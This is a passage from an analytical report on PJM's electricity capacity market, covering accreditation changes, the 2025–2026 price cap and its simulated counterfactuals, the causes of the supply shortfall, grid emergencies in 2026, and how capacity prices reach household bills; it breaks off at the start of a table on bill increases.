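The jump to $269.92 coincided with a major change in how PJM measures capacity. Previously, PJM credited a coal, gas or nuclear plant with its maximum output, minus a discount based on how often the plant broke down. This worked well enough if breakdowns were independent, but many plants can fail together in extreme cold. In December 2022, severe winter weather brought PJM close to ordering rolling blackouts.

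PJM responded by rating every type of plant with a method it had designed for wind, solar and batteries. The method, called effective load-carrying capability, estimates how much one more megawatt of a given type would help in the hours when a shortage is most likely. If gas plants tend to fail at the same time, an additional gas plant is less useful in those hours than its own breakdown record suggests, so PJM gives it less credit.

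Analysts at S&P Global found that the change cut the contribution of gas plants by 21% and coal plants by 16%, which removed 26 GW from the supply PJM counted. The Natural Resources Defense Council blamed this for the price spike. But the 26 GW figure overstates how much the market tightened, because PJM lowered its requirement at the same time to fit the new measurements.

The market had also tightened for reasons unrelated to accreditation. The maximum output of the plants and other resources eligible to provide capacity fell by about 6,500 MW, while forecast peak demand rose by about 3,200 MW. PJM also raised its target reserve margin from 14.7% to 17.8%. Pennsylvania's complaint cited the market monitor's conclusion that PJM's design decisions had made prices about twice as high as supply and demand justified. Other critics think the model itself is wrong. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall,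 Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of the model's errors at $12 billion.

Accreditation still changes from year to year, which can make supply appear to grow when companies have built very little. For 2027–28, PJM required demand response to be available at all hours and changed how it measured winter consumption. Mainly because of these changes, it raised the credit for demand response from 69% to 92%. The amount of demand response PJM bought rose from about 5,500 MW to 7,300 MW, although customers offered slightly less than before.

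In July 2026, PJM similarly bought 3,733 MW more capacity than in the previous auction, but only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades. Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reported that higher accreditation of existing gas plants provided about 2,800 MW. PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, attributed the higher ratings partly to plants' better performance in recent winters. If he is right, the grid is safer than PJM had thought, but it still has few new plants to serve new data centers.

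### The price cap and floor

The demand curve has always had a maximum price. From 2018–19 to 2025–26, it was the higher of the full yearly cost of a new plant and 1.5 times the net cost. In 2020, FERC defended using the full cost after the market monitor challenged it. When plants earn a lot from energy, the net cost is low, and a maximum based on it alone might be too low to attract new plants during a shortage.

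For 2026–27, PJM planned to raise the multiple of net cost from 1.5 to 1.75. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania objected in his 30 December 2024 complaint, asking FERC to limit the price to 1.5 times net cost and stop using the full cost. Otherwise, he argued, customers would pay up to $20.4 billion more over the next two auctions and get almost no new capacity for it. This estimate compared forecast prices under his proposal and PJM's, so it was much less certain than an actual auction result.

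Shapiro mainly argued that a high price can attract only plants that companies are able to build. The connection queue was full, and PJM was holding auctions less than a year before the delivery year instead of the usual three years. PJM's own expert, Samuel Newell, had warned of "high prices that are beyond what is needed to attract new entry". But Newell opposed measures to hold down the price, because investors would see a greater risk that regulators would intervene again.

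PJM and Shapiro settled in January 2025 on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025) approved the limits and dismissed the complaint on 21 April. PJM now rejects any offer above the cap and accepts any offer below the floor. The floor was meant to protect investors from a collapse in prices, but it hasn't affected the result so far because the price has reached the cap in all three auctions since the settlement.

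PJM calculates the cap by dividing $256.75 per megawatt of a plant's maximum output by the accreditation of the gas plant it uses as a reference. That plant's accreditation was 77% for 2027–28, which made the cap $333.44. For 2028–29 it rose to 79%, which lowered the cap to $325. The higher accreditation therefore caused the 2.5% price reduction in July 2026, even though the shortage had become slightly worse.

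The cap was supposed to last for two auctions. In January 2026, PJM's board asked its members whether to extend it for two more. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states supported an extension, according to PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026). FERC approved the extension on 28 April. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains that FERC wanted to keep prices stable while PJM considered broader reforms.

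The Buckeye Institute (2026) and several other policy groups opposed the extension, objecting to a single cap for the whole territory. They said a single cap spread the cost of capacity onto customers in states with plenty of power plants, such as Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia.

### What the auctions would have cost without the cap

After each auction with a cap, PJM reran the calculation without the cap or floor, using the same offers and the ordinary demand curve. PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) and *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) report the first two simulations.

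| Delivery year | Actual price, $ per MW-day | Simulated price, $ per MW-day | Actual cost, $ billion | Simulated cost, $ billion | Extra capacity in simulation, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 329.17 | 388.57 | 16.1 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 2027–28 | 333.44 | 529.80 | 16.4 | 26.3 | about 800 |
| 2028–29 | 325.00 | 554.72 | 16.4 | 29.7 | 77 |

Over the three years, the simulated costs were about $26 billion higher. For 2028–29, PJM would have paid another $13.3 billion and gotten only 77 MW more, about 1% of its shortfall. Nearly all the extra money would have gone to plants that had already agreed to sell for $325 or less.

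The cap also conceals price differences between areas. Without it, the simulated 2028–29 price in ComEd's northern Illinois zone would have been $776.69. The capacity that ComEd could import had fallen by nearly 60% in a year because of plant closures, growing demand and changes on neighboring grids. A developer comparing the actual auction prices would see no advantage in building near Chicago. Bresler acknowledged that the cap prevents prices from reflecting these local conditions.

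This gives some support to the Buckeye Institute's complaint that a single cap treats very different areas alike. But the simulated price was far above $325 everywhere else too, so customers in Ohio and Pennsylvania who depend on the auction would have paid more without the cap, at least in the short run.

PJM warns that it doesn't know how sellers would have changed their offers without the cap. Some might have asked for higher prices, while others might have proposed new plants, kept old ones open or found more customers willing to cut their consumption. The 77 MW was all the year-round capacity that remained unsold in July 2026, so the simulation couldn't have added more at any price. The simulation is good evidence of what the cap saved on the capacity offered, but it can't measure how much capacity the cap kept out of the auction.

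The simulations also assume that PJM would otherwise have used its ordinary demand curve, but FERC might have ordered a lower maximum price anyway after Pennsylvania's complaint. Shapiro's office put the savings at roughly $45 billion over four auctions, one of which PJM has not yet held. This political estimate warrants more caution than PJM's figures for the three completed auctions.

### Does the cap protect customers or deter investment?

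Supporters of the cap think paying more would have achieved little. Bresler said PJM introduced the cap because investors might not be able to build plants in time to benefit from a higher price. American Municipal Power, a PJM member that supplies municipal utilities, told the board it expected this problem to last for at least two more auctions (*Board Questions re Capacity Auction Price Collar Stakeholder Survey Responses*, PJM, 2026).

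Even the simulated price might not have been enough for a new gas plant. In July 2026, PJM was discussing a limit of $555 per megawatt-day for its emergency purchase of capacity. Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, thought that price was probably too low to pay for additional large gas plants, which cost about $3,000 per kilowatt to build. If he is right, removing the cap would have cost customers billions of dollars without producing many of the plants that PJM most wants.

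Opponents reply that the cap can keep out cheaper sources of capacity. The best evidence is the December 2025 auction, in which about 810 MW of capacity went unsold because its owners wanted more than $333.44. Buying it would have closed roughly an eighth of the shortfall, but PJM would have had to pay every seller the higher price, at an extra cost of $9.9 billion.

The cap may do more harm to projects that companies haven't yet proposed. Each PJM auction buys capacity for only one year, but an investor in a power plant needs revenue for decades. PJM warned in its reports on the last two auctions that a cap below the ordinary demand curve can reduce investment. An investor might accept low prices for two years, but PJM has already extended the cap to four. Utility Dive reported after the July 2026 auction that stock analysts expected further reforms to bring "materially lower prices". That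 expectation could discourage companies from building plants even if the current cap expires on time.

Data on new construction don't settle the argument. New plants and upgrades provided 864 MW in the auction for 2025–26, the last one without the cap. They provided 2,669 MW in the next auction, then 774 MW and 525 MW in the two after that. The cap was in force for both the highest and the lowest of these totals, and companies had planned many of these projects long before the cap existed.

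The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents competitive power producers, points to 811 projects totaling about 220 GW in PJM's latest round of connection applications. It sees them as a response to the shortage that the cap hides. But these developers applied while the cap was in force, so it hasn't stopped companies from planning plants. It is still uncertain whether they will build them, and they may expect the cap to be gone by then.

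FERC commissioner David Rosner supported the extension but sympathized with the people who protested it. In a statement, he wrote that "PJM market price signals cannot do the job alone", because states control where companies can build plants and lines. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on higher prices, but it doesn't make prices unimportant.

So far, the cap has probably been good for customers on balance. It saved them a great deal on capacity that was already available, and the simulations suggest that without it PJM would have bought at most a few hundred megawatts more a year from the offers it received. The case for the cap will weaken as PJM returns to holding auctions three years ahead. A typical plant takes about that long to build, so a high price could then bring in plants that aren't available today. PJM plans to decide what should replace the current arrangement from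 2030–31. PJM (2026) called the cap a "limited extension" when defending it to FERC in April.

### The December 2026 auction

PJM has scheduled its next auction, for 2029–30, from 9 to 15 December 2026, although consumer advocates and the market monitor have asked PJM to delay it. The price cap will be $337.83 and the floor $181.91. Both are about 4% higher than in July because the accreditation of the reference gas plant has fallen from 79% to 76%.

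According to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the forecast peak has risen by 3.6% to 171,916 MW, while the reliability requirement has risen by only 1.7% to 158,712 MW. The slower growth doesn't necessarily make the requirement easier to meet. If it happened because PJM now gives plants less credit, existing plants will also provide less accredited capacity than they did in July.

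To meet the new requirement, PJM would need about 9,500 MW more accredited capacity than it obtained for 2028–29. New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW in July. Unless far more supply appears, the price will probably reach the cap for a fourth time.

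## Why supply has lagged and what the shortfall risks

High capacity prices should encourage companies to build power plants. The price has been at least $269.92 per megawatt-day in every auction since July 2024, but in July 2026 PJM bought only 525 MW of capacity from new sources. New plants provided 317 MW of this and upgrades the other 208 MW, according to PJM.

PJM's rules required it to investigate after the December 2025 auction because the reserve margin had fallen more than one percentage point below the target. In its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), PJM described a "transition gap" in which demand grew faster than companies could build. New Jersey's utility regulator also investigated. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues largely agreed with PJM's diagnosis, but they also called the connection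 queue one of the central barriers to new plants.

### How PJM lost its surplus

Owners closed about 54 GW of power plants in PJM's territory between 2011 and 2023, roughly the capacity of New York's entire grid. Many were old coal plants that faced stricter environmental rules and competition from cheap natural gas. Companies built efficient gas plants to replace them, and because demand hardly grew, PJM still had more capacity than it needed. Its reserve margin for 2020–21 was 23.3%, against a target of 15.5%.

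The surplus pushed prices down. Capacity cost $140 per megawatt-day for 2021–22, $50 for the following year and $28.92 for 2024–25. At those prices, owners of struggling plants had a reason to close them, and investors had little reason to build new ones. These decisions made sense while demand was flat, but they left PJM with few spare plants when data centers began to grow quickly.

PJM has changed its explanation for the closures. In July 2025, it told Reuters that state energy policies had closed fossil-fuel plants too early. Seven months later, it said the turnover had been "manageable and even economically efficient" at the time, and attributed it to environmental regulations and economics. The later explanation fits the auction results better, since PJM had a large surplus for most of the years when the plants were closing.

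### Years in the queue

Before a new plant can connect to the grid, PJM must study its effect and work out which grid upgrades it needs. PJM used to study applications roughly in the order they arrived. In the late 2010s it received far more applications than it could handle, many of them speculative, and a project that dropped out could force PJM to redo its studies of the projects behind it. Gianna Murphy and Abraham Silverman found in a 2026 study, cited by Lahvis and colleagues, that gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to agreement.

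PJM stopped processing new applications in 2022 to clear its backlog, which left developers with few ways to respond when prices jumped two years later. If a company decided in July 2024 to build a gas plant, PJM wouldn't start studying the project until the reformed process opened in April 2026, unless it qualified for a fast track. PJM expects these studies to take one to two years. If the company then needed 44 months to develop the plant, which is PJM's latest estimate for its reference gas plant, the plant would open between the end of 2030 and the end of 2031. The company could save time by ordering equipment before the studies finished, but it could lose money if the plant never connected to the grid.

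In its defense, PJM points out that a plant opening by June 2027 probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, so its developer made the main investment decisions when capacity prices were low. This explains well why high prices in 2024 and 2025 couldn't produce plants by 2027. But developers had to decide so early partly because PJM took so long to process their applications.

### Approved but unbuilt

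In 2025, PJM said that 46 GW of projects had permission to connect but remained unbuilt. These projects would more than cover the shortfall, even when counted at their lower accredited capacity. By February 2026, PJM counted about 57 GW of projects that had either a connection agreement or an offer of one. Both figures are separate from the 46 GW that the American Public Power Association gave for projects still waiting in the queue.

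Since 2020, developers who already had permission have canceled signed agreements for about 24 GW of projects, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. At the 79% accreditation that PJM gave its reference gas plant for 2028–29, those gas plants would have provided about 10.7 GW of capacity, more than that year's 6.8 GW shortfall. The actual gain would have been smaller, because the extra supply would have lowered prices and might have led other plants to close.

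Developers need state and local permits as well as PJM's approval. From 2023 to 2025, permitting accounted for 29% of the causes PJM recorded for changes to projects' construction milestones, and supply chain problems for another 23%. PJM also cites an estimate from Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law that at least 30% of large wind and solar projects fail while seeking site approval, largely because of local restrictions and opposition. Local opposition can stop a project that the wider grid needs, though some of it may reflect real harm to neighbors.

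Gas plants also face a shortage of turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens, make most of the large ones. Lahvis and colleagues cite figures from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie that put worldwide orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025, while factories could produce only 60 to 70 GW. The wait for turbines and for the transformers that connect a plant to the grid has grown from about 18 months to three to four years. The manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they overinvested in earlier booms and don't know how long this one will last.

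The shortage has made new plants much more expensive. Efficient gas plants due to open in 2026 or 2027 cost between $1,116 and $1,427 per kilowatt to build, but by early 2026 some estimates for new projects had reached about $3,000. Data centers increase the demand for capacity, and their suppliers also compete for the equipment needed to provide it.

### Why one year of high prices isn't enough

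An investor might spend $2.5 billion on a gas plant over about five years, but a capacity auction guarantees only one year of payment. Few new plants have another source of guaranteed income. In the auctions for 2025–26 through 2027–28, 96.3% of the capacity that was not yet operating when it sold depended on market revenue, according to the market monitor's figures in the New Jersey investigation.

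The consulting firm Brattle estimated the price investors would need. Its estimates of the ordinary net cost of a new gas plant in 2028 ranged from below $200 to more than $500 per megawatt-day, depending on the type of plant and the assumptions. An investor who expected high prices to last could therefore recover the cost of some projects at $325. But if the investor expected cheaper plants to bring prices down soon, Brattle's estimate rose to between $633 and $3,040, because the investor would have to recover the plant's extra construction cost within a few years.

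This helps explain why record prices brought so little investment. The shortage raises construction costs as well as prices, and investors worry that both will fall before they recover their money. They also have to guess whether the forecast data centers will open and what rules PJM will use in later auctions. PJM acknowledges that frequent rule changes, many of which it initiated, have made developers hesitant.

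PJM also competes with neighboring grids for existing plants. It suspects that the price cap encouraged some owners to seek higher payments elsewhere, which may be why some capacity went unsold in December 2025.

### How late auctions shortened the notice

PJM normally holds its main auction more than three years before the delivery year. A developer can then wait for the result before committing to most of the construction cost. Delays while PJM and FERC reconsidered the rules compressed this schedule:

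| Auction | Start of delivery year | Approximate notice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | June 2025 | 10 months |
| July 2025 | June 2026 | 10 months |
| December 2025 | June 2027 | 18 months |
| July 2026 | June 2028 | 23 months |
| December 2026 (planned) | June 2029 | 30 months |

Ten months may be enough to postpone a plant's closure, finish a nearly complete project or recruit customers willing to cut their consumption, but it is too short to build a large plant. The first two auctions at high prices could therefore raise payments to owners of existing capacity but do little to add more.

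Returning to the old schedule will help, but its three years may not be enough for gas plants, which PJM now estimates take 44 months. A 2025 paper by GridLab, a technical advisory group, found that new efficient gas plants often couldn't open until at least 2030, which implies 60 months or more. So developers would still have to reserve turbines before they knew the auction price.

### Who is responsible?

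PJM argues that its reforms have fixed the queue and that the main obstacles are now physical and economic. It also says a shortage was practically unavoidable given how quickly data centers grew. PJM estimates that a large data center can start using power in 12 to 18 months, while Lahvis and colleagues put the time at two to three years. Either is less time than it takes to plan, permit and build most large power plants.

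Drew Maloney, chief executive of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents privately owned utilities, told Utility Dive that the present market benefits plant owners and fails to attract enough supply. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents those owners, replies that they need faster permits, faster connections and stable rules to build the plants they have proposed. Both groups have a commercial interest in the dispute, because some utilities want to build their own plants and recover the cost from customers, while independent producers want to keep selling through the market.

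Julia Hoos, an analyst at Aurora Energy Research, said that new plants needed significantly more than $325 and warned that repeated efforts to hold down prices could lead to an "intervention doom loop". Lahvis and colleagues were more sympathetic to intervention, arguing that politicians have a legitimate reason to protect customers from high prices if permits and equipment prevent companies from responding to them.

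PJM's defense is more convincing for the present than for the past. Its old queue, which PJM itself calls "a primary source of delay", held up projects for years. Faster studies might have let some companies buy turbines before costs rose, but they wouldn't have produced all the missing capacity, because prices were low and developers canceled many projects that had permission to connect. State and local governments control many of the permits, and nobody in PJM's territory can quickly fix a worldwide turbine shortage.

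### The fast track and the reformed queue

In February 2025, FERC approved a one-time fast track that let PJM add up to 50 projects to a group it was already studying. PJM received 89 proposals totaling 21.4 GW in a two-week application window (PJM, 2026). It announced 51 selections that spring. By February 2026, PJM listed 41 fast-tracked projects with 7,897 MW of capacity in its shortfall report and said it had favored upgrades and expansions at existing sites.

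The fast-tracked projects still have to go through the same studies as the rest of their group. PJM doesn't expect to finish negotiating that group's connection agreements until 26 February 2027, nearly two years after applications closed. The fast track let developers skip a much longer wait, but most of its capacity was never likely to help in the first few high-priced auctions.

PJM has also replaced its queue with a "first-ready, first-served" process. PJM now studies projects in groups, and developers must show they control a site and put down deposits that grow as the studies proceed. These requirements make it more expensive to hold a place for a plant the developer doesn't expect to build.

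Lambert (2026) told PJM's members in *Cycle Schedule Update* that the first group under the transition to this process had produced 76 signed agreements for about 13 GW by March 2026. The second group, which includes the fast-track projects, had 278 projects totaling 29.8 GW in February, of which 11.6 GW was solar and 5.5 GW was gas. That total overstates how much the group could reduce the capacity shortfall, because solar plants produce little on winter mornings, when PJM increasingly expects the greatest risk.

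PJM accepted 715 of the 811 applications to the first fully reformed round. The accepted projects total 201.5 GW, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), and include 314 battery projects, 147 gas projects and 117 solar projects. Gas accounts for nearly half the capacity, but Inside Climate News' *Natural Gas Dominates PJM’s First Reformed Grid Queue, Driven by Data-Center Demand* notes that most projects entering PJM's queue have never been completed. Deposits should improve that record, but developers will still need to obtain turbines and county permits.

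Patel (2026) reported in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* that PJM announced more connection reforms in August, along with measures for data centers. By October, PJM had also opened an accelerated process for large projects with state sponsorship.

Restarting a closed plant avoids some of the work of building a new one. Constellation's plan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best-known example in PJM's territory. But all 525 MW of new supply in the July 2026 auction came from new plants and upgrades, with none from restarts. Converting a coal plant to gas can keep it open, but adds capacity only if the converted plant can provide more than the old one did.

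### Federal orders to keep plants running

The federal government can preserve supply more quickly through Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy order plants to run in an emergency. According to EPRINC (2026), an energy research organization, the department has used this power to stop many coal plants from closing and must renew each order every 90 days. Opponents have challenged how broadly the department uses the word "emergency". The department told a court that the emergency need not be imminent, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

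Unlike a new project, keeping an old plant open can help immediately, but the plant may be expensive to run and more likely to break down. Goggin (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation*, objected that fossil-fuel plants accounted for most generator outages during the January storm. That alone doesn't show they were less reliable than others, since they also make up much of the fleet. A fair test would compare the share of each type's capacity that failed.

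The department also issues short orders at PJM's request during extreme weather. Some let plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits. One in January covered about 39 GW of plants, of which 5.2 GW exceeded their limits, and one in early July covered 20.4 GW, of which 3.25 GW did. Other orders let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to switch to their backup generators as a last resort. The department had issued nine of these in 2026 by mid-October, but PJM had never used the authority.

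### What a shortfall means

For 2028–29, PJM has a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20%. It still has more capacity than it expects to need at the peak, but it can handle fewer simultaneous problems than it could at the target. PJM (2026) said after the auction that it would have to operate with "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk" but wouldn't necessarily fail to meet demand.

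Even the 20% target allows for a shortage on one day in ten years. The shortage needn't affect the whole grid or last all day, because PJM would usually order utilities to cut off only as many customers as necessary. With a margin three-quarters the size of the target, the risk of a shortage could be much more than one-third higher, because more combinations of plant failures and hot or cold weather could cause one.

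The same margin would have met PJM's target for 2021–22, which was exactly 14.7%. PJM has since raised the target as it has revised its estimates of demand and of how often plants fail together, especially in winter. If the new model is right, the grid was less secure than it seemed under the old target. Some critics believe the model is too pessimistic, in which case the present shortage is less dangerous than it appears from the auction results.

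When supplies run low, PJM can recall plants from maintenance, reduce exports and ask demand response customers to cut their consumption to avoid blackouts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, groups these emergencies into levels. At level 1, a grid operator expects to need all its available resources and is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer provide all the energy it expected to, but can still maintain its minimum reserves. Involuntary blackouts come only after level 2.

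The 2028–29 shortfall hasn't affected the grid yet, because the delivery year hasn't begun. For 2026–27, PJM bought almost exactly the capacity it needed. The events of 2026 therefore test the grid before the larger shortages arrive.

### January's prolonged cold

Winter Storm Fern hit PJM's territory on 23 January 2026, and very cold weather continued into February. PJM had forecast a peak of about 147,300 MW for the morning of 27 January, which would have broken the winter record of roughly 143,700 MW. Demand instead peaked at 140,049 MW on 29 January, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). On 27 January, it felt 6°F warmer than PJM had expected, and school and government office closures also reduced demand.

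Generator outages varied widely over the two weeks of cold that month, but PJM put them at 24,273 MW for the storm period, about 13% of its fleet. This was far below the roughly 46,000 MW that failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Better preparation by gas producers probably helped. Gas production in the Northeast fell by about 5%, compared with about 30% during Elliott.

PJM still took precautions, issuing a level 1 alert for 27 January and telling owners to save the fuel at about 5 GW of oil-fired plants for the coldest hours. Demand response customers around Baltimore, Washington and the Dominion zone cut their consumption on 25 January because of a transmission constraint. PJM had enough generation to meet demand and maintain its reserves, and it sold up to 3,000 MW of emergency power to the neighboring grid in the Midwest. The result was reassuring, but the weather was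 milder than forecast, which made demand easier to meet.

### The record summer and a difficult autumn

Before the summer, PJM looked well supplied. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory, projected a reserve margin of 26.2% in its *Summer Reliability Assessment*, against a requirement of 18.6%. The assessment counted supply differently from the auction, which had produced a margin of 18.9% for the same year. Larson (2026) reported in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* that NERC didn't consider any region to be at high risk that summer.

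The heat wave at the start of July was severe enough to require emergency measures. On 2 July, the average temperature across PJM's territory, weighted by electricity use, reached a record 97°F. Dajewski (2026) told PJM's members in *June Hot Weather Operations* that the load PJM served peaked at 162,713 MW just before 6 p.m. The record of 168,158 MW also includes the load that customers cut through demand response.

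At the peak, 18,363 MW of generation was out of service. *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, by Hanson, puts the usual seasonal level at 12,800 MW. On 2 and 3 July, PJM declared a level 2 emergency and called on demand response across its territory. It also cut exports, and for part of 3 and 4 July it imported more power than it exported.

When total demand peaked, plants other than wind and solar had to supply 148,990 MW. Later that evening, total demand was lower, but solar output had fallen so much that those plants had to supply 153,498 MW. A grid with a lot of solar can therefore face its greatest risk after demand peaks.

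PJM was also short of transmission into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas. It warned large customers there that it might order them onto backup generators, but never gave the order. As Hanson reported, PJM avoided customer blackouts in both of July's heat waves. According to *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), the second was easier, with a peak of 159,021 MW on 15 July. PJM issued only a level 1 alert and could keep exporting about 6 GW to the Midwest. Wildfire smoke reduced solar output but also the need for air conditioning.

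PJM faced a different problem on 13 and 14 October, when the weather was warm but not extreme and about 61,000 MW of generation was out of service, mostly for planned work. Even after recalling about 10,000 MW from maintenance, PJM had only 66% of its fleet available, and it used demand response on both days. More capacity would have helped, but part of the problem was that owners had to take many plants offline at some point to prepare for winter.

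PJM used demand response on 15 days in 2025 and 2026, compared with eight in the previous ten years, according to Souder. Green (2026) argued in *Alarm Bells Are Sounding for the Grid* that a grid that routinely needs federal emergency powers is operating at its limit. Using demand response is a weaker sign of trouble than using those powers, because PJM pays for it as part of its regular capacity, but using it this often leaves less in reserve for a worse day.

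PJM reported no blackouts caused by a lack of generating capacity in any of these events. The grid got through them with help from demand response, temporary waivers, lower exports and, in January, favorable weather.

### The next winter and the years to 2030

PJM expects to have 182,426 MW of operational capacity for the winter of 2026–27. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026) forecasts a record winter peak of about 147,500 MW, plus 3,200 MW of exports. If outages matched the 24,273 MW of January 2026, PJM would have about 7,500 MW to spare. If they matched the 46,000 MW of Winter Storm Elliott, it would be about 11,000 MW short of meeting its own customers' demand, even with no exports. That shortfall would be well above the 6,113 MW of demand response available at July's peak. PJM could seek imports and use its other emergency powers, but it warns that outages on that scale could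 lead to blackouts.

In its latest assessment, published on 18 November 2026, NERC found that North America's grid was in better shape than before the previous winter. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, reported that NERC still warned that areas of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could run short of electricity in extreme weather if transmission or gas pipelines became constrained.

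The longer-term outlook is worse. In an assessment released in January 2026, NERC listed PJM among at least five regions that could face high risk by 2030, according to the Institute for Energy Research. NERC uses that label for a region that misses its reserve target or exceeds its limit for expected shortages, generally one day in ten years. PJM has already missed its reserve target in the auctions for 2027–28 and 2028–29. Whether it remains short in 2030 depends on how many queued projects are built and how quickly the new data centers arrive.

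## How capacity prices reach household bills

Few household bills show a separate charge for capacity. PJM charges the retail supplier, which usually combines capacity with energy and other wholesale costs in a single supply price per kilowatt-hour. State rules and the supplier's contracts determine when that price changes. The capacity price that took effect on 1 June 2025 raised bills by nearly a fifth in most of New Jersey that month, while Baltimore customers didn't start paying it until September.

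### From PJM to the supplier

PJM divides the capacity it has bought among zones according to each zone's share of forecast peak demand. The zones mostly match the territories of local utilities. The local utility then divides its zone's share among the suppliers that serve customers there. PJM calculates each supplier's charge daily and bills it weekly, according to *Overview of RPM Cost Allocation* (Bruno, 2026). The price is an average of what PJM paid in the main auction and the smaller ones that follow it, plus any local premium.

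A supplier's share of capacity costs depends on how much power its customers used at times of peak demand in an earlier summer. For 2025–26, Met-Ed, a FirstEnergy utility in Pennsylvania, based these shares on the hour ending at 6 p.m. on five days in the summer of 2024, which are listed in FirstEnergy's *Summary of Reconciliation Factors & Default Peak Load Shares*. A household that ran its air conditioner between 5 and 6 p.m. on 16 July 2024, one of those days, therefore added to its supplier's capacity costs for the year that began in June 2025.

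Most households can do little about this. A household that turns off its air conditioner during those five hours lowers its supplier's costs, but an ordinary rate per kilowatt-hour spreads the saving across all the supplier's customers. Businesses are more likely to pay according to their own use in those hours. In an example from NRG's *Special Market Update* (2026), a business responsible for 1 MW of peak demand pays $118,625 a year at the 2028–29 capacity price. NRG is an electricity supplier that also sells a service to help such customers use less at the peak.

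### What a household's share costs

To estimate a household's capacity cost, multiply its share of peak demand by the auction price and the number of days. For a household responsible for 3 kW, or 0.003 MW, the calculation is:

2024–25: 0.003 MW × $28.92 × 365 days = $32

2025–26: 0.003 MW × $269.92 × 365 days = $296

The difference is $264 a year, or about $22 a month.

A figure of 3 kW seems reasonable based on Met-Ed's published averages, which ranged from 2.6 to 3.1 kW in 2025–26 for the four customer groups that appear to be residential. Using those averages instead of 3 kW, the increase is between $19 and $23 a month. The averages vary more across other utilities. For 2026–27, FirstEnergy reported group averages as low as 2.0 kW at Penelec in Pennsylvania and as high as 4.0 kW at Jersey Central Power & Light (JCP&L) in New Jersey. The same price jump would cost customers in those two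 groups about $14 and $30 a month, respectively.

The calculation leaves out several steps. PJM multiplies a supplier's peak demand by the forecast pool requirement and a scaling factor for the zone (PJM, 2024). Applying the 2028–29 requirement of about 0.94 would reduce the $296 to $278. The 2024–25 figure needs a different ratio because PJM still used its old accreditation method that year.

Prices also started at different levels in different zones. *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge* (Shenstone-Harris, Mattioda et al., 2025) lists a 2024–25 price of $49.49 for the zone that includes Washington, D.C., and $73 for Baltimore. A 3 kW household in the Washington zone would have paid about $20 a month more in 2025–26, rather than $22. In Baltimore, the price rose to $466.35, but credits for cheaper imported power reduced the effective cost to about $307.

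For the average household in Washington itself, Shenstone-Harris and colleagues estimated an increase of only $10 a month, or 9% of the bill. They assigned the city 38% of the zone's extra cost, based on its share of the zone's total electricity use, and then divided that amount between homes and businesses. Their result corresponds to a share of about 1.5 kW per household. The figure may be low because Washington has many apartments, but dividing the cost by total instead of peak electricity use could also have affected it.

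### Why the timing differs

In states that separated power plants from local delivery, the utility buys power for households that haven't chosen a competing supplier, which is called default service. Pennsylvania's utilities change their default prices every 1 June and 1 December. Customers of competing suppliers keep the price in their contracts, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *#SaveInPA* (2025), so a household with a fixed price may not notice an increase until it has to renew.

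Each February, New Jersey holds an auction for one-third of the default electricity supply that homes and small businesses will need over the next three years. Two-thirds of the supply for any year therefore comes from earlier auctions, which should soften a sudden price increase.

Replacing only a third of the supply contracts each year did little to soften the 2025 increase. For customers of PSE&G, one of New Jersey's four regulated utilities, the increase was $26.87 on 650 kWh, or about 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, 2025). The new contracts cost 10.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even if the expiring third had been free, replacing it would have raised the average price by 3.6 cents. Some of the increase must have come from contracts that were still in force, probably because they allowed suppliers to adjust for PJM's capacity price.

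Maryland's utilities started charging for the increase at different times. Customers of SMECO, a cooperative in southern Maryland, began paying in June 2025, followed by customers of Pepco and Delmarva Power in August and Potomac Edison in October. For Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), the state regulator spread the whole cost over six spring and fall bills. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *MD PSC Issues Orders to Mitigate Rate Increases* (2025) says the aim was to keep the increase out of the months when bills are usually highest.

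PJM's *Open Access Transmission Tariff* lets a utility that owns power plants offset the charge by providing its own capacity or selling it in the auction. At $269.92 per MW-day, a utility that needs 1,000 MW of accredited capacity and owns 800 MW owes PJM $98.5 million a year and earns $78.8 million, for a net cost of $19.7 million. Its customers still pay for the plants through their regular rates, and they benefit from the auction revenue only if the state commission credits it to them.

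### Did bills rise by more than 20% in June 2025?

In November 2024, well before the Reuters article, Utility Dive reported that bills at some utilities would probably rise by 10% to 20% in June 2025. The table below gives estimated changes in total bills, assuming that households used the same amount of electricity as before.

| Utility | Monthly use, kWh | Monthly increase | Change in total bill |
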